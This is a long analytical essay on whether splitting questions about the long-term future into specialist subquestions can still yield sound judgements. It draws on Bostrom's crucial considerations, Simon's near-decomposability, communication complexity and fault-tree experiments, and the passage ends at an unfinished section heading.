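# Whether decomposed inquiry can integrate all relevant considerations into a sound judgement about long-term futures

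## Why one missed consideration can reverse a judgement about the long-term future

In decomposed inquiry, people split a large question into subquestions, answer these separately, and combine the answers. Someone deciding whether a government should fund a new technology might ask an engineer how soon it could exist, an economist what it would be worth, and a military analyst how dangerous it would be. The purpose is integration, which means forming one verdict that gives every known relevant consideration its due weight, including its effect on the others. Questions about the long-term future, where the effects of an act last for centuries or longer, seem to need decomposed inquiry more than most, because they involve more considerations than one person can study.

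The case for splitting a question into parts is that most people can keep only about seven things in working memory. A chapter on structuring problems from the CIA's Center for the Study of Intelligence (1999) makes this point and adds that the relationships among those things multiply quickly. Four variables have six possible pairings, and eight have 28. The chapter quotes a 1772 letter in which Benjamin Franklin told the chemist Joseph Priestley that hard decisions are hard because the reasons for and against never come to mind together. Franklin advised writing the reasons in two columns over three or four days, striking out those of equal weight on opposite sides, and deciding once a day or two had brought nothing new of importance. The decision theorist Howard Raiffa gave the modern version in 1968, which is to divide and conquer, then join the pieces with "a logical glue". *Divide and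 Conquer* (Tecuci, Schum and colleagues, 2016) calls the approach necessary for complex analysis and contrasts it with holistic judgement, in which one person judges the whole question without first scoring its parts.

The Center's worked example is the purchase of a car. The buyer divides 100 percentage points of importance among attributes such as price and styling, scores three cars on each attribute, multiplies each score by the attribute's weight, and adds up the results for each car. The buyer then varies the weights to see whether the winner changes. Cutting the weight of price to 20 per cent and raising that of styling to 30 leaves the same car in front. A buyer who gets a weight slightly wrong or forgets a minor attribute will usually lose little, but similar mistakes can matter much more in judgements about the long-term future.

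### Considerations that overturn the rest

A crucial consideration is an idea, argument or fact that would overturn people's conclusions about where to direct their efforts. The philosopher Nick Bostrom introduced the term in *Technological revolutions* (2007) and illustrated it in a talk, *Crucial Considerations and Wise Philanthropy* (2014), with the example of a woman walking through a forest with a map, a compass and a heavy load of water. She fine-tunes her bearing and works out how much water she can pour away without running short. Then she notices that the compass's magnet has come loose. The needle may have turned by any amount, so her readings are worthless.

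Where the aim is fixed, Bostrom offers a sharper definition: a crucial consideration radically changes the expected value of pursuing some high-level subgoal, such as getting a certain technology sooner. The expected value of an act is the sum of the values of its possible outcomes, each multiplied by its probability:

EV = p₁v₁ + p₂v₂ + … + pₙvₙ

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a technology has a 90 per cent chance of bringing benefits worth 10 and a 10 per cent chance of causing an accident with a harm of 50. Its expected value is 9 − 5 = 4. If a better study revises the benefits to 11, the expected value rises to 9.9 − 5 = 4.9. If someone then notices that the accident would be irreversible and that its harm would be 500, the expected value falls to 9.9 − 50 = −40.1, which is negative with either estimate of the benefits.

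Bostrom works mostly within utilitarianism, roughly the view that one should bring about as much well-being as possible, whoever enjoys it. The sharper definition therefore leaves out arguments that utilitarianism is false, which could completely redirect a person's efforts without changing utilitarian expected value. He keeps the looser wording for questions that go beyond utilitarianism.

Bostrom uses the term "crucial consideration components" for arguments, ideas or data that settle nothing alone but have a fair chance of playing a central part in a crucial consideration once someone finds what is missing. A case from *Crucial consideration*, an encyclopaedia entry on the effective altruism discussion site EA Forum, can illustrate this. An altruist gives up animal products out of concern for animals in factory farms. She then learns that demand for meat causes more animals to exist, and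 counts this in favour of eating it. Later she comes to believe that farm animals' lives contain more bad than good, and returns to her vegan diet. The effect of demand on the number of animals could count for or against eating meat, depending on whether she thought those animals' lives were worth living.

She knew both facts, so she had a chance to connect them. That connection is less likely if an agricultural economist has the first fact and a biologist who studies animal welfare has the second. The economist has a subquestion about supply and prices, and a conscientious economist who reports only what matters to that subquestion will leave out a fact that seems irrelevant. But each component of a consideration seems irrelevant until someone combines it with the other, and whoever combines the reports cannot use a fact that was left out. Asking everyone to report everything would bring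 back the overload that made people split the question.

### The nanotechnology ladder

Bostrom uses the term "deliberation ladder" for a series of crucial considerations about the same subgoal that pull in opposite directions, one after another. His main example concerns funding for nanotechnology as Eric Drexler described it in his 1986 book *Engines of Creation*, which imagined very small mobile assemblers that build things at the molecular scale. The grant-maker Open Philanthropy distinguishes this idea from the broader current meaning of nanotechnology, which also covers carbon nanotubes and scanning tunnelling microscopes. The ladder runs as follows.

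1. Nanotechnology could bring large gains in medicine, manufacturing and clean energy, so we should fund it. Engineers and economists can judge this.
2. It could also give armies or terrorists new weapons of mass destruction and so threaten humanity's existence. We should not fund it. This step needs people who understand weapons and war.
3. If the technology is possible, somebody will almost certainly develop it, and if responsible people hold back, irresponsible people will do it. We should fund it after all. Here the inquiry needs the history of technology and some international politics.
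4. The responsible countries are already ahead. Extra money would only bring the technology sooner and leave less time to prepare for its dangers, so we should not add any. This depends on up-to-date knowledge of rival programmes.
5. Hardly anyone is preparing, and serious preparation will begin only when a massive project makes people take the prospect seriously. A project that starts earlier starts from a lower technical base and takes longer, which leaves more time to prepare. We should launch it now. The step joins a claim about how societies respond to warnings with an engineering estimate.
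6. Machine superintelligence or ubiquitous surveillance, if either came first, might remove or reduce the danger from nanotechnology. Humanity will have to face the risks of those technologies anyway. We should oppose extra funding. The knowledge needed here comes from outside nanotechnology altogether.
7. Opposition would antagonise nanotechnology researchers and might look anti-science to others. A small group can hardly change a national budget, but it might persuade friendly researchers to add safeguards. We should not oppose the funding. This takes familiarity with scientific communities and an honest view of the group's own influence.

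The verdict reverses at every step, though the last step also changes the question from whether to support funding to whether to campaign against it. Bostrom's slides leave an eighth rung blank.

The steps about weapons and irresponsible developers are harder to separate than they appear in the list. In a scenario from the Foresight Institute's *Policy and Prospects*, Japan, Europe and the United States race to develop molecular manufacturing, and its military potential prompts secret programmes on all sides. The scenario is imaginary and doesn't prove anything about what would happen, but it describes a plausible way for the danger itself to speed up the race. An analyst who studied only the weapons would have no reason to report this effect.

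The two arguments about preparation time differ over when preparation begins. Suppose a project begun today would take 30 years, while one begun 20 years from now would take only 15 because of better tools. The technology then arrives in year 30 or in year 35. If people can prepare from today onwards, waiting gives them five more years. If they begin to prepare only when the project begins, waiting cuts their preparation from 30 years to 15. An engineer could supply all these figures without knowing whether waiting is better, because that depends on when the public starts paying attention.

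In *Superintelligence odds and ends III*, the mathematician Olle Häggström (2014) quotes the Drexler argument as seven premises and conclusions, from the greatness of the risks to a call for immediate research. He considered it as a possible defence of his own work on artificial general intelligence, but admitted that this kind of strategic second-guessing made him very uneasy. The reasoning also has a gap. Starting early lengthens the project, but generous funding once it is under way presumably shortens it. The premises therefore support an early start at a modest pace, whereas the conclusion at this rung of the ladder is that we should push as hard as we can.

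Whether superintelligence or nanotechnology should come first may not depend on how dangerous superintelligence is. Let *a* be the chance that superintelligence leads to catastrophe, *n* the chance that nanotechnology does so if it comes first, and *m* the smaller chance that it does so if superintelligence comes first. Humanity gets through both with probability (1 − *a*)(1 − *m*) if superintelligence comes first and (1 − *n*)(1 − *a*) if nanotechnology does. The factor (1 − *a*) appears in both expressions, so superintelligence first is the better order because *m* is smaller than *n*, and a better estimate of *a* would not help with the choice. But this holds only if *a* is the same in either order and both technologies eventually arrive. For the second condition, Bostrom relies on his technological completion conjecture, which holds that unless civilisation collapses, people will eventually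 develop every generally useful technology that is possible. Someone who doubts that conjecture has no reason to treat this conclusion as final.

On a question like this, someone who has found four considerations can reach the same answer as someone who has found two, and a fifth can reverse it. The number of considerations found is therefore a poor guide to how close the answer is to the truth.

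Each rung of Bostrom's ladder reads as though it settled the matter, which is an exaggeration. In an expected-value sum, a new consideration would add or alter a term, and the sign of the total would change only if that effect outweighed the balance so far. Bostrom assigns no magnitudes to the considerations, and he suspects that the changes in expected value are usually smaller than they first appear. His example shows that plausible arguments can alternate in this way, but the talk leaves open how often they do so with enough force to justify a new decision each time.

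### Why impartial aims meet more reversals

Bostrom thinks such ladders turn up mostly for people who pursue impartial aims across the whole future. Someone who wants a healthy family, a successful career and some relaxation will meet few of them. He suggests several reasons, the most important of which is feedback. Billions of people have tried to live good ordinary lives and seen the results, so basic lessons, such as the need to eat, are already known. Evolution may also have fitted human preferences to the opportunities people can actually use. Impartial concern for well-being, by contrast, extends over billions of years and to advanced civilisations that nobody has experienced.

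His comparison with chess shows why feedback matters. No player can calculate to the end of the game, so a player looks some moves ahead and then scores the position by rough signs: material, mobility, the safety of the king and control of the centre. Players can trust these signs because masters have played many games to the end and know which positions tend to win. Economists score public policy in a similar way, by output, employment, equality and the environment. Nobody has seen how the far future turns out, so we lack this kind of feedback on which signs predict a good outcome.

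Even trivial acts become hard to evaluate when their effects on the whole future count. Bostrom imagines a secretary in Oxford's computer science department who sets up a mailing list so that colleagues don't have to type in each address. This is a small but clear improvement by ordinary standards. But its main effect on the whole future might be to speed up artificial intelligence slightly, which he thinks could make the world worse in expectation, and the secretary will never find out whether it did.

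He gives three further reasons. First, the impartial goal is difficult to understand. The universe may be infinite, in which case it is unclear how to compare infinite amounts of value, or how anyone could change the total. Second, people today may live fairly near a pivotal point in history, close enough to influence what follows but too far away to see how. Such a pivot matters less to ordinary preferences, since hardly anyone values a life of a billion years a million times more than a life of a hundred. Third, some of the concepts used to explore these questions are recent, and people are still finding new results with them.

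All of this is conjecture. Bostrom did not count reversals in different fields, and he chose his ladders because they illustrate the problem. Some of the causes he suggests may also be temporary. If reversals come from recent concepts, or from the fact that few people studied the far future until lately, as the EA Forum's entry suggests, they should become rarer as people do more of this work. But the lack of feedback will last as long as the outcomes lie centuries away. It also undermines Franklin's rule for when to stop. Two days without a new reason are decent evidence that a list is complete if missing reasons usually occur to people within days. When people think about the far future, they may stop finding reasons simply because they "ran out of steam", as Bostrom said of his voting example below.

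### Omission, loss and missed interaction

A decomposed inquiry can fail to account for a crucial consideration in three ways. The first is omission, where nobody in the inquiry finds it. A panel on nanotechnology might gather excellent forecasts and never ask what would prompt people to start preparing. Some omissions concern possibilities that nobody anywhere has thought of.

A consideration is lost when somebody finds it but it doesn't reach the final verdict. For example, a panel's sociologist might explain in an appendix why a campaign against funding would backfire, and the editor of the summary might cut the point as a side issue. *Superintelligence 29*, a reading-group guide to the last chapter of Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence*, lists two questions about the field of AI risk that concern such losses: whether information spreads and comes together effectively, and whether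 people can respond to new crucial considerations.

A missed interaction is harder to see, because every consideration has been recorded but nobody notices that the answer to one part changes what the answer to another implies. Bostrom's other ladder, on whether to vote in a national election, contains a clear case. It starts with the idea that you should vote to help the better candidate win. But one vote is extremely unlikely to decide the election, so you should stay at home. Still, the result affects millions of lives, so even a chance of one in several million makes voting worthwhile. But your vote can decide only a close election, and in a close election about half the voters have backed the wrong candidate. Either the candidates are nearly equal in merit, or voters are very bad at telling which is better, and you may be no better at it than they are. Later steps consider your faith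 in your own judgement, the evidence that people are overconfident, the value of your time and the opinion of your friends.

Suppose two experts split the question of whether a citizen should vote, using invented figures. A statistician puts the chance of a decisive vote at one in 5 million. A policy analyst values the better candidate's victory at 20 million units, where one unit is the burden of going to the polling station. Multiplying these gives an expected benefit of four units, so the citizen should vote. But the calculation needs the expected value of that victory *given* that the election is tied, and a tie is evidence that this value is small. If it is only 2 million units, the expected benefit is 0.4 units and she should stay at home. Both experts answered their own questions correctly, and the error arose when someone else multiplied their answers.

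More research can repair an omission and fuller reporting can prevent a loss, but finding a missed interaction requires somebody to compare the considerations with each other. As in the CIA's example, the number of comparisons grows faster than the number of considerations. Eight considerations make 28 pairs and 50 make 1,225, and some interactions involve three or more considerations. If a different specialist handles each consideration, checking each pair requires a conversation between two people who may see no reason to talk.

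Anyone who hopes to rely on decomposed inquiry for long-term decisions therefore needs answers to three questions:

1. Can people split such a question and put it back together without changing the answer?
2. Can teams, or individuals working alone, avoid neglecting considerations that matter?
3. If neither can manage this completely, what would count as partial progress?

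## When a question can be split without changing its answer

A question is separable if people can answer its parts independently and combine the answers without error. Sums are the simplest case. A charity that wants to know how many blankets it has can get a count from each warehouse and add up the counts. Staff at one warehouse don't need to know what the others hold, and the person adding needs only one number from each.

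A decision can have the same form. Let x₁, x₂, …, xₙ be the options chosen in its n parts. The decision is additive if its total value is

V = f₁(x₁) + f₂(x₂) + … + fₙ(xₙ)

where each term depends on one part alone. A change in one part then alters the total by the same amount whatever happens in the others, so whoever handles that part can choose without consulting anybody. The CIA's car buyer took this form for granted when he scored price and styling separately and added the results.

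Deciding the parts of an additive decision separately can still go wrong if the parts share a limit. A parliament that voted separately on each tax and each item of spending could approve every item on its merits and end up with a deficit nobody wanted. This is why parliaments usually vote on the budget as a whole.

Splitting a product takes more care than splitting a sum. The altruist who wondered about eating meat had to multiply the change in the number of farm animals by how good or bad an average animal's life is. An economist can estimate the change in number and a biologist the quality of life, and anyone who knows to multiply can combine their estimates, provided that the number of animals doesn't affect how they live. The question can therefore be split into separate estimates but not separate recommendations, because the economist can't recommend more animals or fewer without the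 biologist's estimate.

### Nearly separable systems

Few real questions are exactly separable, so people who split them usually rely on them being nearly separable. Herbert Simon's *The Architecture of Complexity* (1962) illustrates near-separability with a building whose outer walls let no heat through. The walls between rooms insulate well but not perfectly, and thin partitions divide each room into cubicles. At first every cubicle has a different temperature. After several hours, the cubicles within each room have almost the same temperature, though the rooms may still differ widely. After several days, the whole building is at nearly one temperature.

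Simon called such a system nearly decomposable, meaning that interactions within each part are strong and interactions between parts are weak but not negligible. Each part behaves almost independently of the others in the short run, and depends on them only in an aggregate way in the long run. Once the temperature within each room has evened out, for example, one thermometer per room is enough to predict what happens next.

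The length of time a question covers therefore matters a great deal. Suppose two rooms start 20 degrees apart and the gap shrinks by 3 per cent an hour as heat leaks through the wall. After three hours the rooms still differ by about 18 degrees, so a forecaster could have ignored the leakage. After five days the leakage has closed nearly all of the gap, leaving about half a degree. A question about the coming centuries gives weak links a long time to act, so specialists can't safely work in isolation. They may still be able to work from summaries of each other's results, as the single thermometer suggests.

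Simon thought that many real systems are nearly decomposable, though he acknowledged that almost none of the systems one could imagine are. Under his "empty world hypothesis", most things are only weakly connected to most other things. For example, the price of a commodity depends mainly on the prices and quantities of a few others, plus some broad measures such as the average price level. But he made an exception for consumption, which is strongly linked to most of the economy.

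He also saw that the evidence might be one-sided, because we might largely fail to observe or understand complex systems that lack this structure. We would then know mostly about systems that are easy to split. The way we describe things adds to the problem. An outline has no natural place for a detail that connects points under different headings, so writers tend to leave it out.

Near-decomposability also relies on small causes having small effects. *Simon on complexity* (2013), a commentary on Simon's later writing, treats non-linear causation as a problem for near-decomposability. In a chaotic system, a tiny difference can grow until it determines the outcome, so a link can't be ignored just because it is weak.

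### What a split saves and how it fails

People accept these risks because splitting can save an enormous amount of work. Simon imagined a safe with ten dials, each with 100 settings. A burglar who tries combinations blindly needs about fifty billion billion attempts on average. If the safe is defective and each dial clicks at its correct setting, he needs about 500. *My decomposition of the alignment problem*, an essay on how to give AI systems the right goals, makes the general point that when parts are independent, their degrees of freedom add up instead of multiplying. It adds that the problem, not the person solving it, determines which parts are independent.

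The saving disappears if the signal from one part depends on the state of another. Suppose a shipping office decides whether to buy container ships and a port office decides whether to install container cranes. For each office, 0 means keeping the old equipment and 1 means switching. The joint payoffs, in invented units, are as follows.

| | Port office: 0 | Port office: 1 |
|---|---|---|
| **Shipping office: 0** | 10 | 6 |
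| **Shipping office: 1** | 6 | 20 |

Both offices start at 0. Each correctly finds that switching alone would lower the payoff from 10 to 6. Both therefore stay at 0 and miss the payoff of 20 they would get by switching together.

Adding up their reports makes the joint switch look worse still. Each office reports a loss of 4, so someone who adds the losses will expect a joint switch to leave a payoff of 2. The true payoff is 18 higher, and this difference measures the interaction:

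20 − 6 − 6 + 10 = 18

In an additive decision the result is always zero, so the calculation tests separability. But it requires the payoff of the joint switch, which neither office has any reason to work out. Asking for every joint payoff also soon becomes impossible as the number of offices grows. Twenty offices with two options each can test their individual switches with 20 comparisons, but their choices can be combined in 1,048,576 ways.

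The result can also depend on the order in which the offices act. Suppose the shipping office has switched and the port office hasn't, so the payoff is 6. If the shipping office acts next, it will switch back and the payoff will be 10. If the port office acts next, it will switch too and the payoff will be 20.

### Searching under a fixed division

In *Division of Labor, Organizational Coordination and Market Mechanisms in Collective Problem-Solving*, the economists Marengo and Dosi studied which divisions of a problem allow people to find the best solution. In their model, a problem has N components, each set to 0 or 1, and a ranking of all 2ᴺ combinations. A division groups the components into blocks. Searchers may change only one block at a time, and they keep a change if the whole combination ranks at least as high as before. The division is fully adequate if they can reach the best combination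 from every starting point.

Their worked example has three components. The best of the eight combinations is 100, with the first component at 1 and the others at 0, and the next best is 010. Searchers who change one component at a time can get stuck at 010, because any single change from there makes things worse. Three of the eight starting points always lead to 010. Four can lead to either combination, depending on the order of the changes, and only a search that starts at 100 is sure to end there.

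Putting the first two components in one block solves this problem. Searchers at 010 can then change both at once and reach 100, and every other starting point also has a route there. The third component can stay in its own block, so this inquiry needs a joint discussion between only two of the three specialists.

For some problems, no division is adequate. If the second-best combination differs from the best in every component, moving from one to the other requires changing every component together. The shipping and port offices are the smallest such case. Marengo and Dosi also found that weak but widespread interactions can prevent a clean division. In randomly generated problems with 12 components, a small amount of interdependence was enough to make the smallest adequate block contain all or nearly all of them.

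People who will settle for a good solution can search faster by using smaller blocks. Removing one component from the largest block halves the expected search time. In one simulation of a problem with no adequate division, searchers who changed one component at a time were ahead for the first 180 rounds, but by then they had stopped improving. Searchers who could change all 12 components at once improved slowly and reached the best combination after more than 3,000 rounds. An organisation that compared the two methods early would have kept the first, even though it never reached the best combination.

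A changing environment also favoured larger blocks. Marengo and Dosi simulated competing organisations and replaced the ranking of combinations from time to time. As the changes became more frequent, organisations with larger blocks took over, even on problems that could be adequately divided into single components, because a new ranking sometimes left an organisation in a very bad position and larger blocks let it make bigger jumps out.

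These results come from an abstract model, which assumes that searchers learn at once, without effort or error, whether each change has improved the whole combination. So a bad division can keep them from finding the best answer even with perfect feedback, which questions about the far future lack.

### The cost of putting the parts together

The two offices could solve their problem by exchanging a few numbers, but other questions would require people to exchange almost everything they know. Communication complexity, a branch of computer science, measures how much information they must exchange. Umans's *Communication Complexity* describes the basic model, which Andrew Yao introduced in 1979. Two people each hold a fixed part of the information, and both know the question. The model counts only the messages between them, however much thinking each person does.

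Suppose two people each hold a list of a million yes-or-no entries. To find the total number of yeses, one can send the other a count, which takes about 20 binary digits (bits). But any method that checks whether their lists are identical without ever making a mistake needs at least a million bits in the worst case, as many as sending a whole list.

To see why, suppose a method always used fewer than a million bits. There would be more possible lists than possible exchanges of messages, so there would be two different lists, A and B, for which the exchange is the same whether both people hold A or both hold B. If one person held A and the other held B, each would see the same messages as if the lists matched, and they would wrongly conclude that they did.

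*A Brief Introduction to Communication Complexity* gives a different proof of this bound and shows that it also holds for the question of whether two lists have any item in common. Decomposed inquiry often raises the similar question of whether one team relies on anything that another has ruled out, and the teams' conclusions alone won't answer it. A randomly chosen yes-or-no question about two lists will almost certainly require the maximum amount of communication as well.

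Two people can compare their lists by exchanging much less information if they accept a small chance of error. They can choose a random set of positions, including each with a probability of one half, and tell each other whether they have an odd or even number of yeses there. If their lists differ, their replies will disagree half the time, so 20 rounds will miss a difference only about once in a million. This method does not work for finding an item that both lists share.

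Real questions are not chosen at random, and real reports contain a lot of repetition and structure. A 300-page report may rest on five assumptions that can be stated in a few lines. But its author can choose the right five to pass on only if she knows which ones matter to the other teams. If that depends on what those teams have found, she needs to learn something about their work before she can summarise her own.

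### Small worlds

The statistician Leonard Savage argued in *The Foundations of Statistics* (1954) that a rational person would, in principle, choose among complete plans for life with every possibility in view. Nobody can do this, so people analyse what Savage called a "small world", a simplified setting that lumps many possibilities together. In his example, a man named Jones can buy a sedan, buy a convertible or keep his thousand dollars. The simplest analysis treats these as three definite outcomes. But owning the convertible could turn out in many ways, depending on repairs, the weather and much else, so what the small world treats as a definite outcome is a gamble once more possibilities are considered.

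The simplification is safe if each outcome has the same expected value under every event that the small world distinguishes. Jones can then assign one number to owning the convertible and ignore the rest. The voting calculation violated this condition because a victory was worth less given a tie.

A violation can be impossible to detect from inside the small world. Suppose a treaty has a 50 per cent chance of failing. A foundation can arrange to receive emergency supplies if the treaty fails, or the same supplies if it holds. They are worth 3 units to the foundation if the treaty fails and 1 unit if it holds. The expected values are therefore

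0.5 × 3 = 1.5 and 0.5 × 1 = 0.5

An analyst who treats "receiving the supplies" as one outcome with one value will see that the foundation values the arrangement for failure three times as highly as the one for success. He will infer that the foundation thinks failure is 75 per cent likely. All the foundation's choices between bets for these supplies will fit that false probability, so checking them for consistency will not expose the error. To find it, the analyst would have to learn from outside his small world that the supplies are worth more when the treaty fails.

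Savage recognised that a small world could satisfy all his rules of rational choice and still yield the wrong probabilities. He had no general rule for choosing a good small world, and thought the choice might depend on judgement and experience. Each subquestion in a decomposed inquiry is a small world, and a specialist can answer it flawlessly without learning whether its boundary is in the wrong place.

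### Whether long-term questions are separable enough

A split tends to hide a reversal when the answer to one part determines whether something in another part is good or bad. In the nanotechnology ladder, for example, the value of an early project depends on what would prompt people to prepare. Other reversals involve no interaction between the parts. The irreversible accident in the earlier expected-value example made the sum negative by its size alone, and a fixed split can account for that as long as the person studying accidents reports the harm.

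The case against a fixed split is strongest here. Inquirers choose the split at the start, when they know least about which parts affect each other. More effort on each part won't repair a bad split, just as the shipping office would gain nothing from estimating its loss of 4 more precisely.

However, an interaction reverses the sign of an effect only if it is larger than the effect itself. The shipping office's switch is worth −4 if the port keeps its old cranes and +14 if the port also switches. The interaction is the difference, 18, which is more than enough to offset the loss of 4. An interaction smaller than 4 would have left switching a bad idea in both cases.

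Even weak interactions can change a verdict if there are enough of them. Suppose an inquiry has ten parts whose separate effects add up to +60. The ten parts form 45 pairs. If each pair's interaction changes the total by at most 1, and larger groups have no further effect, the total can't fall below 15, so the verdict stays positive. If the separate effects add up to only +20, the same interactions could make the total negative. Splitting is therefore riskiest when large benefits and large harms nearly cancel, which may be common for technologies that could transform the world.

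Inquirers may also only need to know whether an act does more good than harm, which is easier than the task in Marengo and Dosi's model, where searchers had to find the best of 4,096 combinations. If the empty world hypothesis holds for the question, a few well-chosen joint discussions could be enough.

People can also revise the split as they learn. In *Humans Select Subgoals That Balance Immediate and Future Cognitive Costs*, Binder, Mattar and colleagues (2025) asked people to rebuild towers from virtual blocks. Participants couldn't move a block after placing it, and a careless placement could leave a gap that no available block would fill. When they chose which section to build next, they seemed to weigh the progress it would bring against the effort of planning it, and possibly the effort of planning later sections too. This suggests people can judge which piece to take on next without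 dividing the whole problem in advance. But the participants could see the outline of the finished tower, and nobody has a comparable outline of the far future.

Marengo and Dosi describe a systematic way to revise a division. It starts with every component in its own block and checks whether searchers can reach the best combination from every starting point. If they can't, it merges the smallest blocks responsible and checks again. Inquirers can follow the same general idea by starting with narrow questions and joining two whenever they find that one answer depends on the other. They can't run the check, though, because it needs a complete ranking of the combinations, and anyone with that ranking already knows the best answer.

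### Finding the right parts

Marengo and Dosi conclude that finding the best division of a problem is harder than solving the problem. In the essay *Towards the Operationalization of Philosophy & Wisdom*, Ruthenis makes a similar claim about intellectual work in general, arguing that the core of philosophy is the search for assumptions that divide a domain into parts people can study separately. Physics, chemistry, economics and psychology all grew out of philosophy, and a physicist today can work without training in psychology because earlier thinkers found a way to study the two subjects separately.

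Ruthenis describes a good division more precisely, as one that identifies a few high-level facts that make the remaining details approximately independent of each other. The fragments of a spinning gear have a great deal in common, but once you know the gear's material and speed of rotation, you learn little more about one fragment by examining another. The single thermometer reading in each of Simon's rooms plays a similar role to the gear's material and speed.

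Decomposed inquiry can use the same idea. Suppose ten specialists' answers affect each other only through whether superintelligence arrives before nanotechnology. Each specialist can give one answer for each order without consulting the others, and whoever combines the 20 answers can treat each order separately. But someone first has to notice that only the order of arrival connects their answers.

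Describing the choice differently can have a similar effect. The two offices got stuck because they asked "should shipping switch?" and "should the port switch?" They could instead ask "should our equipment match?" and "which type should shipping use?" If both start with old equipment, they keep it matched and compare the two types. New equipment gives 20 and old equipment gives 10, so they switch together. If their equipment doesn't match at the start, making it match improves the payoff, and they can then choose the better type. The payoffs haven't changed, but answering one question at a time now leads to the best result from every starting point.

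Ruthenis supports his claim about difficulty by comparing two kinds of work. An entire field may struggle to find a useful set of concepts, whereas any competent researcher can apply one that already exists. This is plausible, but he relies partly on intuition and on famous successes. The comparison also concerns divisions good enough to found a science. An inquiry meant to inform a single decision may need only a rough division and a few corrections.

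His account suggests a more specific reason for concern about long-term questions. People find good divisions by trying them on many examples and discarding those that fail. Chemists, for example, could keep burning and weighing samples, and they gave up the theory that burning things release a substance called phlogiston partly because it required phlogiston to have positive mass in some materials and negative mass in metals. There are no completed cases on which to test a division of the question of how to improve the next thousand years. People can try it on historical decisions whose effects are already visible, but the interactions that mattered over fifty years may not be the ones that matter over a thousand.

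## How people list considerations, and what they leave out

Anyone who splits a question into parts has to list them, and nobody will study a part that isn't on the list. The usual precaution is to end the list with "other", a catch-all for every possibility not yet described. This should limit the damage from omissions, because people who suspect their list is incomplete can give "other" more weight. Psychologists have tested whether people do this, using the question of why a car won't start.

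### Fault trees with missing branches

A fault tree is a diagram of the ways something can fail, with a branch for each group of causes. Engineers draw fault trees for hazards too new to have useful statistics, so they must use judgement to choose the branches. In *Fault Trees*, Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein (1978) studied how people's estimates for the same problem change when the tree is drawn differently.

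*Facts vs. Fears* (Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein, 1980) describes the main experiment, in which three groups of college students saw versions of a tree showing why a car might fail to start. One group saw the full tree, which had six named branches (battery, starting system, fuel system, ignition system, other engine problems, and mischief) and a seventh for all other problems. The second group's tree omitted the starting, ignition and mischief branches, and the third group's omitted the battery, fuel and engine branches. The researchers warned all the students that the named branches probably didn't cover every possibility. The students then estimated how many of every 100 starting failures came from each branch, including "other".

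Students who saw the full diagram of car failures put 7.8 per cent of them under "other" and 39 per cent under starting, ignition and mischief combined. Removing those three branches doesn't make such failures less common, so students who saw the shortened diagram should have put 46.8 per cent under "other". They put roughly 16 per cent there. About 8 of the 39 percentage points moved to "other", and the rest went to the three remaining branches.

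A second experiment gave the same result and also found, more worryingly, that people who saw a pruned tree thought a car was less likely to fail to start. A committee that lists only three of the six ways a technology could cause a disaster may therefore underestimate the total danger as well as misjudge where it comes from.

Professional mechanics with an average of about 15 years' experience were almost as insensitive to the missing branches as the students.

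Fischhoff and colleagues also found that when they presented one branch as two, people gave the two pieces together more importance than the undivided branch. Adding detail to the whole tree, or to some of its branches, had only small effects. Whether a group of causes had its own branch seems to have mattered more than how fully the tree described it.

### Why "other" gets too little weight

*Where Is the Fault in Fault Trees?* (Russo and Kolzow, 1994) tested three explanations. The first is availability, the tendency to judge how common something is by how easily examples come to mind. The branches on the page remind people of some causes, so they may overlook causes whose branches are missing. The second is ambiguity. Someone might think of a faulty ignition switch, find no ignition branch, and count it under "battery" because both are electrical. The third is credibility, meaning that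 people may trust whoever drew the tree to have included everything important.

To tell these explanations apart, Russo and Kolzow studied separately which causes people thought of and how they sorted causes into branches, and varied how credible the cover story was. They concluded that availability is a broad threat to estimates of this kind and that ambiguity can add to it. Inquirers can reduce ambiguity by defining their headings more carefully, but this doesn't help someone who hasn't thought of the ignition system.

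Fox and Clemen (2005), in *Subjective Probability Assessment in Decision Analysis*, suggest a different explanation, that people begin by giving every listed possibility an equal probability and then adjust too little towards what they believe. Suppose a forecaster's evidence supports a 10 per cent chance of catastrophe this century, but she adjusts only halfway from her starting point to that figure. If her list has two entries, "catastrophe" and "no catastrophe", she starts at 50 per cent and ends at 30. If it has four entries, three of them kinds of catastrophe, she starts at 75 per cent and ends at 42.5.

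This fits the finding that two branches get more weight than one, but it can't fully explain the pruned trees. With four branches, an equal share is 25 per cent, so a student who started there and moved too little towards 46.8 per cent would have ended between the two. The actual figure was lower than both, at about 16 per cent. The students seem to have treated "other" as less than a full branch, as one would expect if few examples of it came to mind.

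### How spelling out a possibility changes the verdict

The psychologists Amos Tversky and Derek Koehler built a general theory around such effects. According to Tversky and Koehler (1994), in *Support Theory*, people attach probabilities to descriptions of events, so two descriptions of the same event can get different probabilities. A person comparing a hypothesis H with an alternative A judges the probability of H to be

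P(H) = s(H) / (s(H) + s(A))

where s is the support for a description, roughly the strength of the evidence that it brings to mind. "An accident" brings some deaths to mind. "A traffic accident, a drowning, an electrocution or any other accident" brings more, although it covers exactly the same deaths. Spelling out H therefore tends to raise its judged probability, and spelling out A tends to lower it.

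Suppose a committee is deciding whether to fund a technology that will turn out either well, with a value of 10, or badly, with a value of −20. The phrase "it turns out well" has a support of 6, and "it turns out badly" has a support of 2. Replacing either phrase with a list of three kinds of benefit or harm doubles its support. These figures are invented.

| What the committee spells out | Judged chance of a bad outcome | Expected value |
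|---|---|---|
| Neither | 2/8 = 25% | +2.5 |
| Harms only | 4/10 = 40% | −2.0 |
| Benefits only | 2/14 ≈ 14% | +5.7 |
| Both | 4/16 = 25% | +2.5 |

The committee will fund the technology unless its list spells out the harms but not the benefits. The verdict can therefore change without anyone making a false statement or discovering a new fact. Spelling out both sides restores the original answer here only because it doubles the support for each. A committee with three specialists in weapons and one in medicine will probably list more harms than benefits, whatever the true balance between them.

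The theory doesn't establish which of these figures is closest to the truth. Listing more harms may correct an estimate that was too low because people had forgotten some, or it may push a reasonable estimate too high.

People might also give a possibility more weight because they take its appearance on the list as a hint from the experimenter. To test this, Tversky and Koehler asked people to take the last digit of their telephone number and estimate what percentage of couples have that many children. The estimates for the digits still added up to more than 100 per cent, even though nobody could have thought the experimenter had picked the digit.

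The effect is weaker when people estimate frequencies than when they estimate probabilities, though the students with the pruned trees were estimating frequencies and still made large errors. Support theory also implies that the judged probabilities of a hypothesis and its only alternative add up to 100 per cent, but Idson, Krantz and colleagues, in *The Relation between Probability and Evidence Judgment*, found some pairs that added up to more and others that added up to less. An inquirer therefore can't correct for the wording of a list with a standard discount.

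### Forgetting one's own objectives

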